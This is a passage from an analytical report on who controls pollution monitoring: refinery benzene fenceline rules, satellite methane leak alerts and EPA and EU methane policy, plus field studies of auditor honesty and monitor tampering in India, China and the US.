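Fewer refineries now exceed the action level. The environmental group Environmental Integrity Project (2020) counted 10 in the third quarter of 2019. Its later count was 12 for 2020 and six for 2023, as summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Cancer-Causing Benzene Cut In Half At US Refineries In 2023*.

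Follow-up was often poor in the early years. *The EPA Should Enhance Oversight to Ensure that All Refineries Comply* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2023) examined data from 118 refineries between January 2018 and September 2021. Twenty-five exceeded the action level at least once. Thirteen of these went on to have ten or more two-week periods above 9 µg/m³. Three of the 13 never got their annual average back below the action level, and six others did but then exceeded it again.

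The auditors also read eight corrective action plans from four refineries. Only one of the four refineries stayed below 9 µg/m³ in all five sampling periods the auditors checked after each plan. Five of the plans lacked completion dates for some measures, although the rule requires them. Neither EPA nor the state has to approve a plan, so they have no formal way to reject a bad one.

A refinery that exceeds the action level breaks the rule only if it fails to look for the cause or to take suitable action, and the rule sets no deadline for bringing the average back down to 9. State officials told the auditors that this made it hard to know when to penalise a refinery. EPA's enforcement office fairly replied that repeated high readings may have a different cause each time, and that a refinery may have dealt properly with each. But this also means a refinery can stay above the action level for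 years while officials work out whether it has done anything wrong.

Of the nine refineries that the auditors ranked worst, only one had faced enforcement action over its benzene readings by September 2021. This was HollyFrontier's refinery in Artesia, New Mexico, where Δc once reached 998 µg/m³. The company had identified a tank as a cause and planned to remove it, but then put it back into service. EPA sent a notice of violation in May 2020.

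EPA's 2025 alert describes the agency's first settlement under the rule, reached that spring, without naming the refinery. The details closely resemble those of the Artesia case. Benzene at the fence began to fall when the company emptied a leaking tank and rose again when it returned the tank to use. The annual average reached 290 µg/m³. The company agreed to deal with the sources and to install real-time monitors. If this was Artesia, the tubes had identified the problem well, but the settlement came about five years after the notice.

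Philadelphia Energy Solutions ranked second. It first exceeded the action level in January 2019, had an explosion that June and stopped refining in July. From then until September 2021, benzene at its fence was above 9 µg/m³ in 57% of the sampling periods, apparently because of the remaining tanks and the dismantling work. EPA inspectors visited three times in the summer of 2019, but they were there to deal with hydrogen fluoride, a more urgent danger. A mobile survey in October 2020 found no high benzene levels, but it lasted only one day. By March 2022 the site had reported a Δc of 3.2, after more than two years of mostly high readings and no enforcement. The number of refineries above the action level therefore probably fell partly because this one closed.

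According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Enhance Oversight*, EPA had completed all but one of the auditors' six recommendations by June 2026. The remaining one was to tell state agencies what counts as a violation. The 2025 alert explains part of this, for example by stating that a late or incomplete corrective action plan is a violation.

It is harder to establish whether the monitors reduced emissions. In The Daily Climate's *EPA seeks to slash chemical plants' cancer-causing emissions*, an EPA spokesperson said that benzene concentrations had fallen by an average of 30% since the programme began, and called this evidence that monitoring works. The auditors also found a downward trend. But both findings are based on concentrations at the fence, which the refineries measured themselves. All refineries had to start monitoring at about the same time, so there is no unmonitored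 group for comparison. The 2015 rule also changed other emission standards, and refineries processed less oil during the pandemic in 2020. Monitoring very likely helped at some sites, since companies used the readings to trace emissions to particular tanks, but it cannot account for the whole 30% fall.

### Company monitors and agency monitors

California's law lets people compare the monitors a refinery runs at its fence with those an agency runs in the neighbourhood. The refinery chooses where to put its monitors, following guidance from the air district. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, complains that some refineries leave out parts of their sites, such as storage tanks, and that districts have granted exemptions. This is a serious gap if it is still common, because EPA inspectors often trace high benzene readings to tanks.

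The district places its own monitors at or near places where people are especially vulnerable to pollution. These monitors give a better idea of what residents breathe, including pollution from other plants and traffic. But a fence monitor is better for finding a leak, because benzene from the refinery has usually thinned out by the time it reaches the district's monitors, and their readings may not distinguish it from benzene from other sources.

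The law relies on whoever runs each system to calibrate and maintain it. The refinery therefore looks after the instruments that could expose its own leaks, and operators in other industries have manipulated their own monitors' readings. A later bill, SB 674, would have required outside auditors to check the fence monitors. It would also have required refineries to monitor the whole site and notify the public when emissions passed a threshold, according to the California Senate's *SB 674 Fact Sheet*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 674 (Gonzalez)* (2023) says the bill would have extended monitoring to biofuel refineries and more chemicals. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the same month, according to the bill history in the California Legislature's *Air pollution* (2024).

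Assembly Bill 1647 sets no limit on how long either kind of monitor may be out of service, and data for comparing their downtime are hard to find. In the federal programme, where companies run the monitors, five refineries failed to report data for at least one two-week period between January 2019 and September 2021, and a refinery in Lima, Ohio, missed 13 periods in a row, or half a year. Agency-run monitors may be no more reliable, since some in EPA's own radiation network were broken in 2011.

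The public should be able to see readings from both systems in real time. In the San Joaquin Valley, the refinery must publish the fence data, and its fees pay for the community monitors, according to the San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *Petroleum Refinery Air Monitoring*. Having two sensor operators is useful. If a community monitor registers a sharp rise while the wind is blowing from the refinery and the fence monitors show nothing, the district has good reason to inspect the fence monitors. Under the federal rule alone, EPA would usually have only the readings from the refinery's own tubes.

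### Benzene from somewhere else

Refiners object that they may be held responsible for other companies' benzene. Oil & Gas Journal's *Refinery fence-line monitoring to impact petrochemical operators* explains that readings at the fence can include emissions from petrochemical units on or next to the site, and the refinery rule does not cover those units. EPA lets a refinery apply for a site-specific plan, under which it puts extra samplers near the other source, works out how much benzene comes from there, and subtracts that amount from its Δc.

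EPA had approved 13 such plans by the time of the audit. The auditors reviewed all five of Valero's and found that each relied only on a computer model to estimate the benzene from other sources, although the rule requires extra samplers. At Valero's Corpus Christi East refinery in Texas, the measured Δc for one period was 385 µg/m³, but the refinery reported 3 µg/m³ after deducting the model's estimate. The deduction, which removed 99% of the reading, may have been right, but nobody had measured the benzene it was meant to represent. EPA staff told the auditors that models tend to overestimate emissions, which in this case would make the deduction too large. EPA agreed to have the plans amended and stated in its 2025 alert that the rule does not authorise models for this purpose.

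The refiners' concern is still reasonable, particularly in places like Corpus Christi where several plants are close together. EPA recommends instruments that measure benzene almost continuously, because an operator can compare each rise with the wind direction at the time. These instruments can help a refinery show that the benzene came from a neighbouring plant, which a two-week sampling tube rarely can.

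The trade group AFPM also objects, in *Fenceline Monitoring for Benzene*, that the annual average may stay above the action level for as many as 25 further periods after a refinery has fixed the problem. In the example with six periods at 22, a refinery that repaired the leak at once and returned to a Δc of 6 would still have an average of 9.7 for another 20 periods, or about nine months. The rule partly allows for this by judging the repair on the next two-week value, so the refinery would not need a corrective action plan. But it would have to begin a new search for the cause after every period in which the average was too high, even though it had already fixed the leak. That seems wasteful, though the later searches should be short.

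### The extension to chemical plants

In April 2024 EPA extended fence monitoring to roughly 220 chemical plants. The rule, usually called the HON rule, covers six pollutants: benzene, ethylene oxide, chloroprene, vinyl chloride, ethylene dichloride and 1,3-butadiene. Plants had to start collecting data by 15 July 2026, but they don't have to correct high readings until July 2027, according to ALL4's *2026 Chemical Sector Lookahead*. The public was also to see the first data in July 2027.

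The Trump administration began to undo the rule before any of these dates. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider the rule (Trinity Consultants, *Regulatory Uncertainty Rises as EPA Reconsiders Multiple NESHAP Rules*, 2025). EPA also invited companies to request exemptions by email. During 2025 President Trump gave more than 50 plants two more years to comply, according to Mother Jones' *Trump is unraveling a hard-won rule to reduce toxic pollution* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Communities Face Broken Promises on Air Pollution Monitoring* (2026) reports that on 13 July 2026, two days before sampling was due to start, the administration exempted 20 more plants, five of them in Louisiana.

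The president may grant such exemptions if they serve national security and the technology needed to comply is unavailable. In his proclamations, he argued that the rule placed "substantial burdens" on an industry that supplies critical materials. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, said that some of the deadlines were unrealistic and that the technology for certain requirements did not exist. Environmental and community groups sued in October 2025, arguing that the claims were false and a pretext. Abel Russ, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, said in the Environmental Defense Fund's *Community, Health and Environmental Groups Sue* that the plants emit more carcinogens than EPA had assumed, and that this made monitoring at the fence especially important.

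The rule also requires new pollution controls. The industry's case may be stronger for some of those, but it is weak for benzene monitoring because more than 100 refineries have used the sampling tubes for years. The president could have delayed the expensive equipment and let the sampling go ahead, which would at least have shown which plants had the worst leaks.

The exemptions cover about a third of the plants. The monitoring requirement was still in the federal code in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Fenceline monitoring provisions*, so under the rule the other two-thirds should now be sampling. EPA has said it will propose a rewrite of the rule in autumn 2026, which could remove the requirement before the public sees any results. Earthjustice's *EPA Yields to Industry in Air Pollution Rule for Chemical Manufacturing Plants* reports that EPA proposed fence monitoring in December 2024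 for plants that make polyether polyols, an ingredient of foam, but has already dropped it from the final rule. The exemptions do not affect the 2015 refinery rule, and in September 2025 EPA was still investigating refineries for breaking it.

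## Satellite detection of methane leaks

On 23 October 2015 a well blew out at Aliso Canyon, an underground gas storage site on the edge of Los Angeles. Employees of the owner, Southern California Gas, found the leak on a routine inspection. People in nearby Porter Ranch could smell the gas, and thousands of them later moved out. Nobody knew how much was escaping. The gas was mostly methane, which is invisible and warms the climate about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years.

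The first figures came from a small research aircraft. Anderson (2016), in *California's Methane Leak Doubled the Emission Rate of Los Angeles*, reports that the state's energy commission already had the pilot and scientist Stephen Conley under contract to monitor pipelines, so he could start measuring about two weeks after the blowout. He flew back and forth through the plume at different heights, downwind of the well, while instruments on board measured the methane in the air. For each part of the plume's cross-section,

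gas passing per second = extra methane per cubic metre × wind speed × area

and adding up all the parts gives the leak rate. NOAA's *Methane emissions from the 2015 Aliso Canyon blowout in Los Angeles, CA* describes a check on the method. On one flight, a van drove underneath the aircraft and found nearly the same concentrations at ground level as at the lowest flight height, so the aircraft had not missed a dense layer of gas below it.

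The resulting paper, *Methane emissions from the 2015 Aliso Canyon blowout in Los Angeles, CA* (Conley, Franco and colleagues, 2016), draws on 13 flights between 7 November and 13 February. The leak reached 60 tonnes of methane an hour, about as much as all other sources in the Los Angeles basin together, and released 97,100 tonnes in total. It lasted 112 days, according to EarthSky's *Biggest ever US methane leak from California blowout*, so it averaged 36 tonnes an hour. At that rate, about 13,000 tonnes would have escaped before the first flight. Without Conley's existing contract, the state might have waited much longer for a reliable measurement.

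Afterwards, California's air regulator required gas storage sites to continuously monitor the air upwind and downwind, and to check every wellhead daily or fit it with a permanent sensor. The sites' operators run these monitors themselves, as refineries do with the monitors at their fences.

### How a satellite measures a leak

Conley had to fly through the gas, but a satellite can measure methane from a distance, as can an aircraft with a similar instrument. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light. Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels up to the satellite, and if it crosses a plume on the way, it arrives weaker at those wavelengths. Analysts compare the plume with its surroundings to work out how much extra methane there is above each square metre, and add this up over the whole plume. They then need to know how fast the wind is carrying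 the gas away:

leak rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed / length of the plume

If a plume one kilometre long contains 500 kilograms of extra methane and the wind is blowing at 3 metres a second, the leak rate is 1.5 kilograms a second, or 5,400 kilograms an hour. If the wind speed is actually 2 metres a second, the rate is only 3,600 kilograms an hour. Few sites have a wind gauge, so analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model, which is one of the main sources of error. In a blind test in Arizona in 2021, Stanford University researchers released known amounts of gas while satellites passed overhead, and about three-quarters of the estimates were within 50% of the true rate. Estimates this accurate can distinguish a huge leak from a moderate one, but they are a poor basis for charging a fine per kilogram.

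Satellites also differ in how small a leak they can detect. Some cover most of the world every day, but their pixels are several kilometres wide and dilute small leaks too much to notice, so they can pick out a single plume only above about 10,000 kilograms an hour. Others have pixels about 30 metres wide and can detect leaks down to about 100 kilograms an hour under good conditions, but they pass over the same place less often. The Aliso Canyon leak peaked at six times the higher limit. A leak at the lower limit would take about 110 years to release as much methane as Aliso Canyon.

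Since the method needs reflected sunlight, it fails at night and under cloud. It also works badly over water, snow, forests and mountains and in the far north, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions*. A country may therefore have no recorded leaks because it is cloudy. Short leaks are also easy to miss. If a satellite passes every five days and half its passes are cloudy, it has only a 10% chance of seeing a leak that lasts one day, but it would almost certainly see one that lasts 112 days.

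### The UN's alert system

UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which began as a pilot in January 2023. It started with oil and gas sites, and in May 2026 UNEP announced its extension to coal mines and landfills, according to Down To Earth's *UN methane alert system expanded to coal and waste sectors* (2026). *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes how an alert comes about:

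1. Software scans new satellite images for possible plumes. At least two experts then check each one independently, for example to see whether the plume's shape fits the wind direction.
2. Analysts compare the location with ordinary photographs and with databases of oil and gas sites, and name the site and its likely operator.
3. The observatory emails the government, usually between one and seven days after the detection. The alert gives the coordinates, the time, the estimated leak rate and pictures of the plume. If the operator belongs to UNEP's voluntary reporting partnership, it receives the alert as well.
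4. The government is supposed to contact the operator, which looks for the source and reports back.
5. Thirty days after the alert, the observatory publishes the detection and whether anyone has replied. It keeps watching the site, so it can tell whether a reported repair worked.

The observatory sends alerts only for plumes no more than 15 days old that it can trace to a particular site, according to UNEP (2025). Three-quarters of the leaks observed since 2023 released more than 1.5 tonnes of methane an hour, and a quarter released more than 5 tonnes.

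Governments and companies learn of a leak a month before the public does. UNEP (2022) originally planned to publish after 45 to 75 days. The delay gives the observatory time to check its data and the operator time to investigate, and the threat of publication gives both a reason to hurry. A 30-day delay is acceptable because methane's main harm is to the climate and builds up over years, but it would be indefensible for a gas that could poison people nearby.

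### Why most alerts go unanswered

MARS cannot force anyone to respond. Reuters' *Super-warming methane gas is being tackled too slowly, UN says* (2025) reports that the observatory received answers to 12% of 3,500 alerts in 2025, compared with 1% the year before. According to WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), the observatory had sent more than 5,000 alerts by July 2026, and the share answered had risen only to 13%.

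The observatory counts an alert as answered when the government sends information about the leak, even if the operator has done nothing about it. By November 2026, the observatory had confirmed action at 46 sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). Many alerts are about the same source. In 2025, UNEP counted about three plumes per source. If that ratio has held, the alerts cover roughly 1,600 sources, and the observatory has confirmed action at about 3% of them.

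Although these repairs were few, the five most recent, in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico, dealt with 125,000 tonnes of methane, more than Aliso Canyon released. Some repairs were also cheap. At one site in Kazakhstan, workers found a leaking valve by looking, listening and applying soap foam, and repaired it quickly. Other leaks require a plant to shut down or a company to invest in new equipment, so even a willing operator may take months to fix them.

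Alerts go unanswered partly because they often do not reach anyone whose job is to deal with them. By early 2026, 24 countries had named a contact person or office for MARS. Nearly a third of the sources in these countries received a response, compared with 2% in the 14 countries that had received alerts but had no contact. The IEA concludes that naming a contact clearly improves the response rate. It probably does, but governments that care about methane are also more likely to name one, so the comparison exaggerates the effect. Yemen, one of the poorest countries in the world and at war for years, answers nearly all its alerts, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle.

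The IEA also recommends that governments give the contact legal power to demand an answer and a repair. Its non-binding timetable allows 30 days for the most urgent leaks and 90 days for the least urgent.

In June 2026 UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced a programme to raise the response rate to 80% by 2030, as Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026) reports. Ten countries had reached that level at the time. By November UNEP counted 13, including four new ones, so one of the original ten seems to have fallen below it. According to New Energy World, the rate is the number of sources for which the observatory has received a response, divided by the number for which it has sent an alert. A government could therefore reach 80% by responding to alerts without repairing any leaks. A target for confirmed repairs would be more meaningful,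 though harder to meet.

### Who owns the satellites

MARS uses data from 35 satellites, 17 of them for its alerts. Many, including Europe's Sentinel-2, the American Landsat and the German EnMAP, belong to governments. An oil company cannot move or switch off any of these, so they come close to the standard of independent detection. The images are public, so an operator that doubts an alert can have its own experts check them. By contrast, scientists who doubt a finding from the nuclear test ban network may need a contract to see the data.

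The observatory's funding is also largely independent of the oil companies. UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) lists the observatory's donors as the European Commission, four governments, the Bezos Earth Fund, Google.org and the Global Methane Hub. But two of the governments, Australia and Canada, have large gas industries. The observatory depends on the companies to explain what happened at a site, because only they can say which valve was open and why.

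Private satellites fill some of the gaps. GHGSat, a Canadian company, has traced 8.3 million tonnes of methane to more than 3,000 sites, according to Altiorem's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), a summary of an IEA report. It sells its measurements to oil companies and other customers. Such a company can afford to build more satellites, but it has no duty to publish their measurements.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, owned MethaneSAT and paid for it with donations. The satellite was designed to measure the total emissions of whole oil and gas fields, including the many small leaks that other satellites miss. It went into orbit in March 2024 and lost contact with the ground in June 2025, with no second satellite to take over. MARS had used MethaneSAT to look for regions with high methane levels, but it could carry on with its many other instruments. The loss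 was more serious for field-wide measurements, which few other satellites could provide. A space agency that runs a series of satellites usually has the next one planned, while a charity would have to raise the money again.

### Certified outsiders in the United States

EPA designed its Super Emitter Program to give operators a legal duty to respond to leak reports, which MARS lacks. The program was part of a methane rule for the oil and gas industry that the agency finalised in March 2024. Outsiders such as satellite companies and non-profit groups could apply to EPA for certification, and would have to use a detection method that EPA had approved. If they found a leak of at least 100 kilograms an hour, they could report it to EPA within 15 days. EPA would check the report and forward it to the likely operator, which would have five days to begin an investigation and 15 to send EPA the results.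 According to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026), the operator would also have to take certain corrective actions. EPA planned to publish the notices and the operators' responses online.

The oil industry opposed the rule, partly because companies feared that EPA would blame them for someone else's leak. This can happen because a satellite image shows where a plume is but not who owns the equipment underneath. IEA acknowledges that a MARS alert may name the wrong operator, and that the source may lie up to 100 metres outside the visible plume. In a crowded oil field, several companies may have equipment within that distance. As a safeguard, both systems let the company reply that the site is not its own. Under MARS, the official in charge should then contact neighbouring operators.

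A related fear is that publication will damage a company's reputation over a leak that was brief or already repaired. A single image cannot show how long gas escaped. For example, a company in the Middle East received a MARS alert about gas released during maintenance. A company can explain this in a published reply, provided that readers see it next to the accusation. But if an operator finds no leak, the detection may still be correct, because the leak may have stopped. In a document for officials, the IEA says that MARS detections are "very rarely wrong". It gives no error rate, however, and UNEP's observatory, which runs MARS, helped with the document.

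Companies also objected to being accused by private groups that are accountable to nobody. The Environmental Defense Fund, for example, campaigns for stricter methane rules, goes to court over them, and for a time owned a satellite that could have supplied evidence against the companies. EPA responded by requiring outsiders to be certified. An early draft of the rule would have had them send their notices straight to the operator. Under the final rule, notices went through EPA, which could withdraw certification from anyone who repeatedly submitted faulty data. This seems a fair answer, because a campaign group's motives matter much less if a regulator has approved its method and checked its measurement. However, it makes the programme dependent on the regulator's willingness to run it.

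That willingness disappeared when the government changed in 2025. EPA announced in *Oil and Gas Regulations Powering the Great American Comeback Fact Sheet* (2025) that it would reconsider the whole methane rule. In July it postponed the Super Emitter Program by 18 months, to 22 January 2027. The Environmental Defense Fund and nine other groups challenged the postponement in court the same day, in *Petition for Review* (2025), but EPA confirmed the postponement in December. The programme has never taken effect, so nobody knows what share of its notices operators would have answered.

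On 29 October 2026 EPA opened comment on a proposal to abolish the programme altogether. It gives three main reasons:

- There is too little evidence about how long large leaks last and what causes them.
- The rule's other requirements to find and repair leaks should already prevent them.
- The Clean Air Act may not allow EPA to certify outsiders and act on their notices in this way.

The first reason is weak because the programme would have required operators to find out how long a leak lasted and tell EPA, even though a brief satellite observation is itself poor evidence of duration.

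The second would be stronger if EPA were keeping its other requirements as they are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *EPA's Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026) that the same proposal may weaken some of them. At low-production wells, for example, operators could replace instrument inspections with quarterly visits in which staff look, listen and smell for leaks. Jon Goldstein of the Environmental Defense Fund told KJZZ, in *Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas* (2026), that old, low-producing wells account for most of the methane from oil and gas production. If he is right, the proposal would relax inspections where most of the gas escapes and also remove the outsiders who might have detected the leaks.

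The legal objection is the most serious, because certifying private detectors was new and no court has settled whether the act permits it. Congress could remove the doubt by explicitly authorising such a programme.

Cost is a poor argument against this part of the rule. Groom's *US Set to Roll Back Methane Leak Controls* reports EPA as saying that scrapping the programme would save $45 billion a year. According to National Law Review, that figure is EPA's estimate of the benefits of the entire proposal from 2027 to 2050, or about $1.9 billion a year. Outsiders would have paid for the detection, and operators would have had to act only when someone reported a large leak.

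The public can comment until 16 December 2026. If EPA goes ahead, some states will still have similar programmes of their own.

### Delays to the European rules

The European Union relies more on companies' own measurements. Its methane regulation, in force since August 2024, requires energy companies in the EU to measure and report their emissions and to look for and repair leaks. It also applies to imports, which gives the EU some influence over wells it cannot inspect. Importers of oil, gas and coal have had to report information about their suppliers' emissions since May 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EU Methane Regulation* (2026). From January 2027, they were also to prove that suppliers under newer contracts monitored methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's.

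The United States, a large supplier of gas to Europe, asked the EU to exempt US companies from reporting emissions data until October 2035, as Reuters' *US demands EU exempt its gas from methane emissions law, document shows* (2025) reported. The EU's energy commissioner refused to change the law. War with Iran disrupted energy supplies in 2026, and importers warned that they might not find enough gas that met the law's requirements. In July the European Commission decided to waive penalties for three years, according to Arab News' *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (2026), and in October it proposed a delay of one year.

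EU governments and the European Parliament agreed on a two-year delay instead. Importers would have to prove equivalent monitoring from January 2029 and report the methane emitted per unit of energy from August 2030. Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, and governments must still formally endorse it, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers*. The shortage of compliant gas was a real problem for importers, but a waiver of penalties already protected them from it. Adding the delay removes much of their reason to press suppliers for better measurements before 2029. The Commission must also review by January 2028 whether Europe has enough independent verifiers to check the companies' reports.

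## What the networks share and what field studies found

The table compares the six networks on the four questions about control and adds a column for what happens after a high reading. The refinery row describes the federal rule, not California's.

| Network | Who owns and pays for the sensors | Who operates them | Who receives the data by right | What the public sees, and when | What a high reading triggers |
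|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German radiation probes and EURDEP | The German state | BfS | German authorities; bodies that contribute data to EURDEP | Unverified hourly readings; a European map of daily averages and maxima | BfS must investigate |
| US reactor data link | The plant | The plant | The NRC, once the plant declares an Alert; nearby states with an agreement | No direct access | The plant decides whether to declare an emergency |
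| Radiation posts in Fukushima | The Japanese state | The NRA | The NRA | Live readings at the post and online | Officials decide on protective measures |
| Nuclear test ban network | Host states own them; CTBTO pays for most | Host states | All signatory states | What CTBTO or a government releases | Each state judges for itself |
| Benzene tubes at refineries | The refinery | The refinery | EPA, every quarter | Two-week results, up to about five months later | The refinery must find the cause and begin repairs |
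| Methane satellites (MARS) | Governments and private companies | Space agencies and private companies | The government concerned, usually within a week | Detections and replies, after 30 days | A request for a reply, with no legal force |

In three of these networks, the monitored party can block or delay the data. A refinery can fail to put out its tubes, a reactor crew can be slow to open the data link, and a host state can cut off its own stations, as Russia probably did in 2019. Operators do not control the German probes, the Fukushima posts or the satellites, but a public agency may neglect or remove its own sensors.

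The operator is the first to get monitoring results at a refinery or reactor, while governments are the first to get them from the test ban network and the methane alerts. Germany and Fukushima are the only places where residents can see a reading almost as soon as officials do.

None of the six arrangements combines sensors outside the operator's control with a duty on the operator to act. Only the refinery rule legally requires the operator to look for a fault and repair it in response to a measured value, and the refinery itself handles the tubes that produce that value. The satellites are much harder to tamper with, but nobody has to respond to their alerts. EPA's Super Emitter Program would have combined the two for methane, but it has never taken effect.

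The table cannot show how much these differences matter, because the networks monitor different hazards in different countries. Economists have measured how some of these differences affect ordinary air and water pollution.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which is supposed to visit three times and take samples. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly. The rules included safeguards, such as barring a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowing the regulator to strike off dishonest auditors. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

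Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a random half of them to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
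- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also took measurements at plants that had stayed in the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of particle readings from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a figure just under the limit saves the cost of measuring and attracts little attention.

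Across all pollutants, false reports of compliance made up about 29% of readings in the old system. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues found that about six months after the last audits, these plants' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the estimated reduction in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because plants only slightly over the limits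 had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the highest 0.5% of readings, the effect fell from 0.21 to 0.14. They tested the four changes together, so they cannot determine how much each contributed. The bonus seems to have helped, because reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus began. But the changes probably depend on one another, since without the repeat visits an auditor could take both the fixed fee and a bribe.

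In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random, and plants now pay a fixed price for audits. J-PAL does not mention repeat visits or an accuracy bonus in its account of the new rules. If Gujarat left them out, the experiment is weak evidence that random assignment and fixed prices work without them. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who make the repeat visits might eventually collude with the auditors.

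### Automatic monitors in China

Local officials in China had a similar conflict of interest, because the central government judged them partly on pollution figures they supplied themselves. The government then had cities install monitors that reported readings automatically. Cities made the change on different days, and *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) made 654 separate comparisons of reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after those dates. Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after the change and stayed higher.

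The air could hardly have become a third dirtier overnight, on a different date in each city. New instruments might read higher than old ones for reasons unrelated to misreporting, but that would probably affect nearly every city. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimates were positive in just over 70% of cities, and 33 were statistically significant on their own. Many cities had probably been underreporting pollution, though the individual estimates are too uncertain to show this for most of them.

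Automation made it harder for officials to change the figures, but they still tampered with the readings by changing the air around the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that spraying water near a station was a common trick and that officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the samplers. They sometimes took the cotton out when the readings became suspiciously low.

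In 2016 the environment ministry therefore took nearly all of the roughly 1,500 national stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It chose the firms by tender, spread each firm's stations over several provinces, and covered the operating costs itself. In principle, this gave the stations independent instruments and independent funding.

However, the six firms also sold monitoring equipment, which cities were free to buy. The chance that a city had given a contract to the firm now running its monitors was 12.5% before the reform and rose by 16.6 percentage points afterwards. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be eligible for promotion, not from those whose leaders were too close to retirement. After a city signed a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues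 estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefit.

This is a working paper, and its evidence is weaker than the Indian experiment's because cities chose when to sign contracts and satellites measure air quality much less precisely than stations do. Collusion is still the more convincing explanation, because if cities had bought equipment because they were serious about pollution, the air should have improved in the satellite data too.

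A central fund may therefore not be enough if the monitored party can reward the monitor in some other way. A ban on other business between them would prevent this. Fisman and colleagues speculate that the government avoided such a ban because it might have deterred firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

### Pollution on unmonitored days

Many American air monitors do not run every day. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), intermittent sites typically operate once every three, six or 12 days, on a predictable schedule. A factory that wants to appear cleaner than it is can therefore reduce its emissions on the days when monitors run.

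Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure air quality around monitors that run one day in six. The air was significantly dirtier on days when the monitors were off. The gap came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when pollution was high and the area risked breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood product factories and mines, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

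The difference was small. A press article reposted as Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute* puts it at 1.6%. Suppose the same gap applies to the pollutant that the monitor measures. If the level is 100 on the five unmonitored days and 98.4 on the monitored one, the true average is

(5 × 100 + 98.4) / 6 ≈ 99.7,

so the monitor understates pollution by about 1.3%. That is unimportant for most places, but an area whose true average was 1% above the limit would appear to comply. A continuous monitor would solve the problem, and so would a random schedule that nobody outside the agency knew in advance. The unannounced visits in Gujarat worked on the same principle.

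A monitor can also stop recording on a day when it should be running. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a way to test whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air, by comparing the timing of shutdowns with the expected pollution. In an interview with Resources, Zou pointed to a rule that discourages missing data. Under EPA's Acid Rain Program, power plants need permits for the sulphur dioxide they emit. If too much of a plant's data is missing, EPA fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent value. A plant that usually emits 100 units an hour but recently reached 160 would have to account for 160 in each missing hour. Zou said that plants in the programme supply very complete data. The test ban network has no such rule, and a host state whose stations stop sending data risks little more than embarrassment.

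### From everyday pollution to rare accidents

Researchers could detect the cheating in these studies because they had a second measurement that the suspects did not control, or at least knew the date the method changed. They also had agreed units and legal limits. When an auditor and a college disagreed about the particles in a chimney, both had measured the same thing in the same way.

A textile plant pollutes on most working days, so a visit ten days after the audit is a fair check, but a checker who arrived ten days after a reactor vented gas might find nothing. Frequent readings can also reveal tampering through patterns, such as the cluster of figures just under Gujarat's limit, but a single false reading during a rare accident would leave no such pattern. To catch rare accidents, the second sensor therefore has to be running when they happen.

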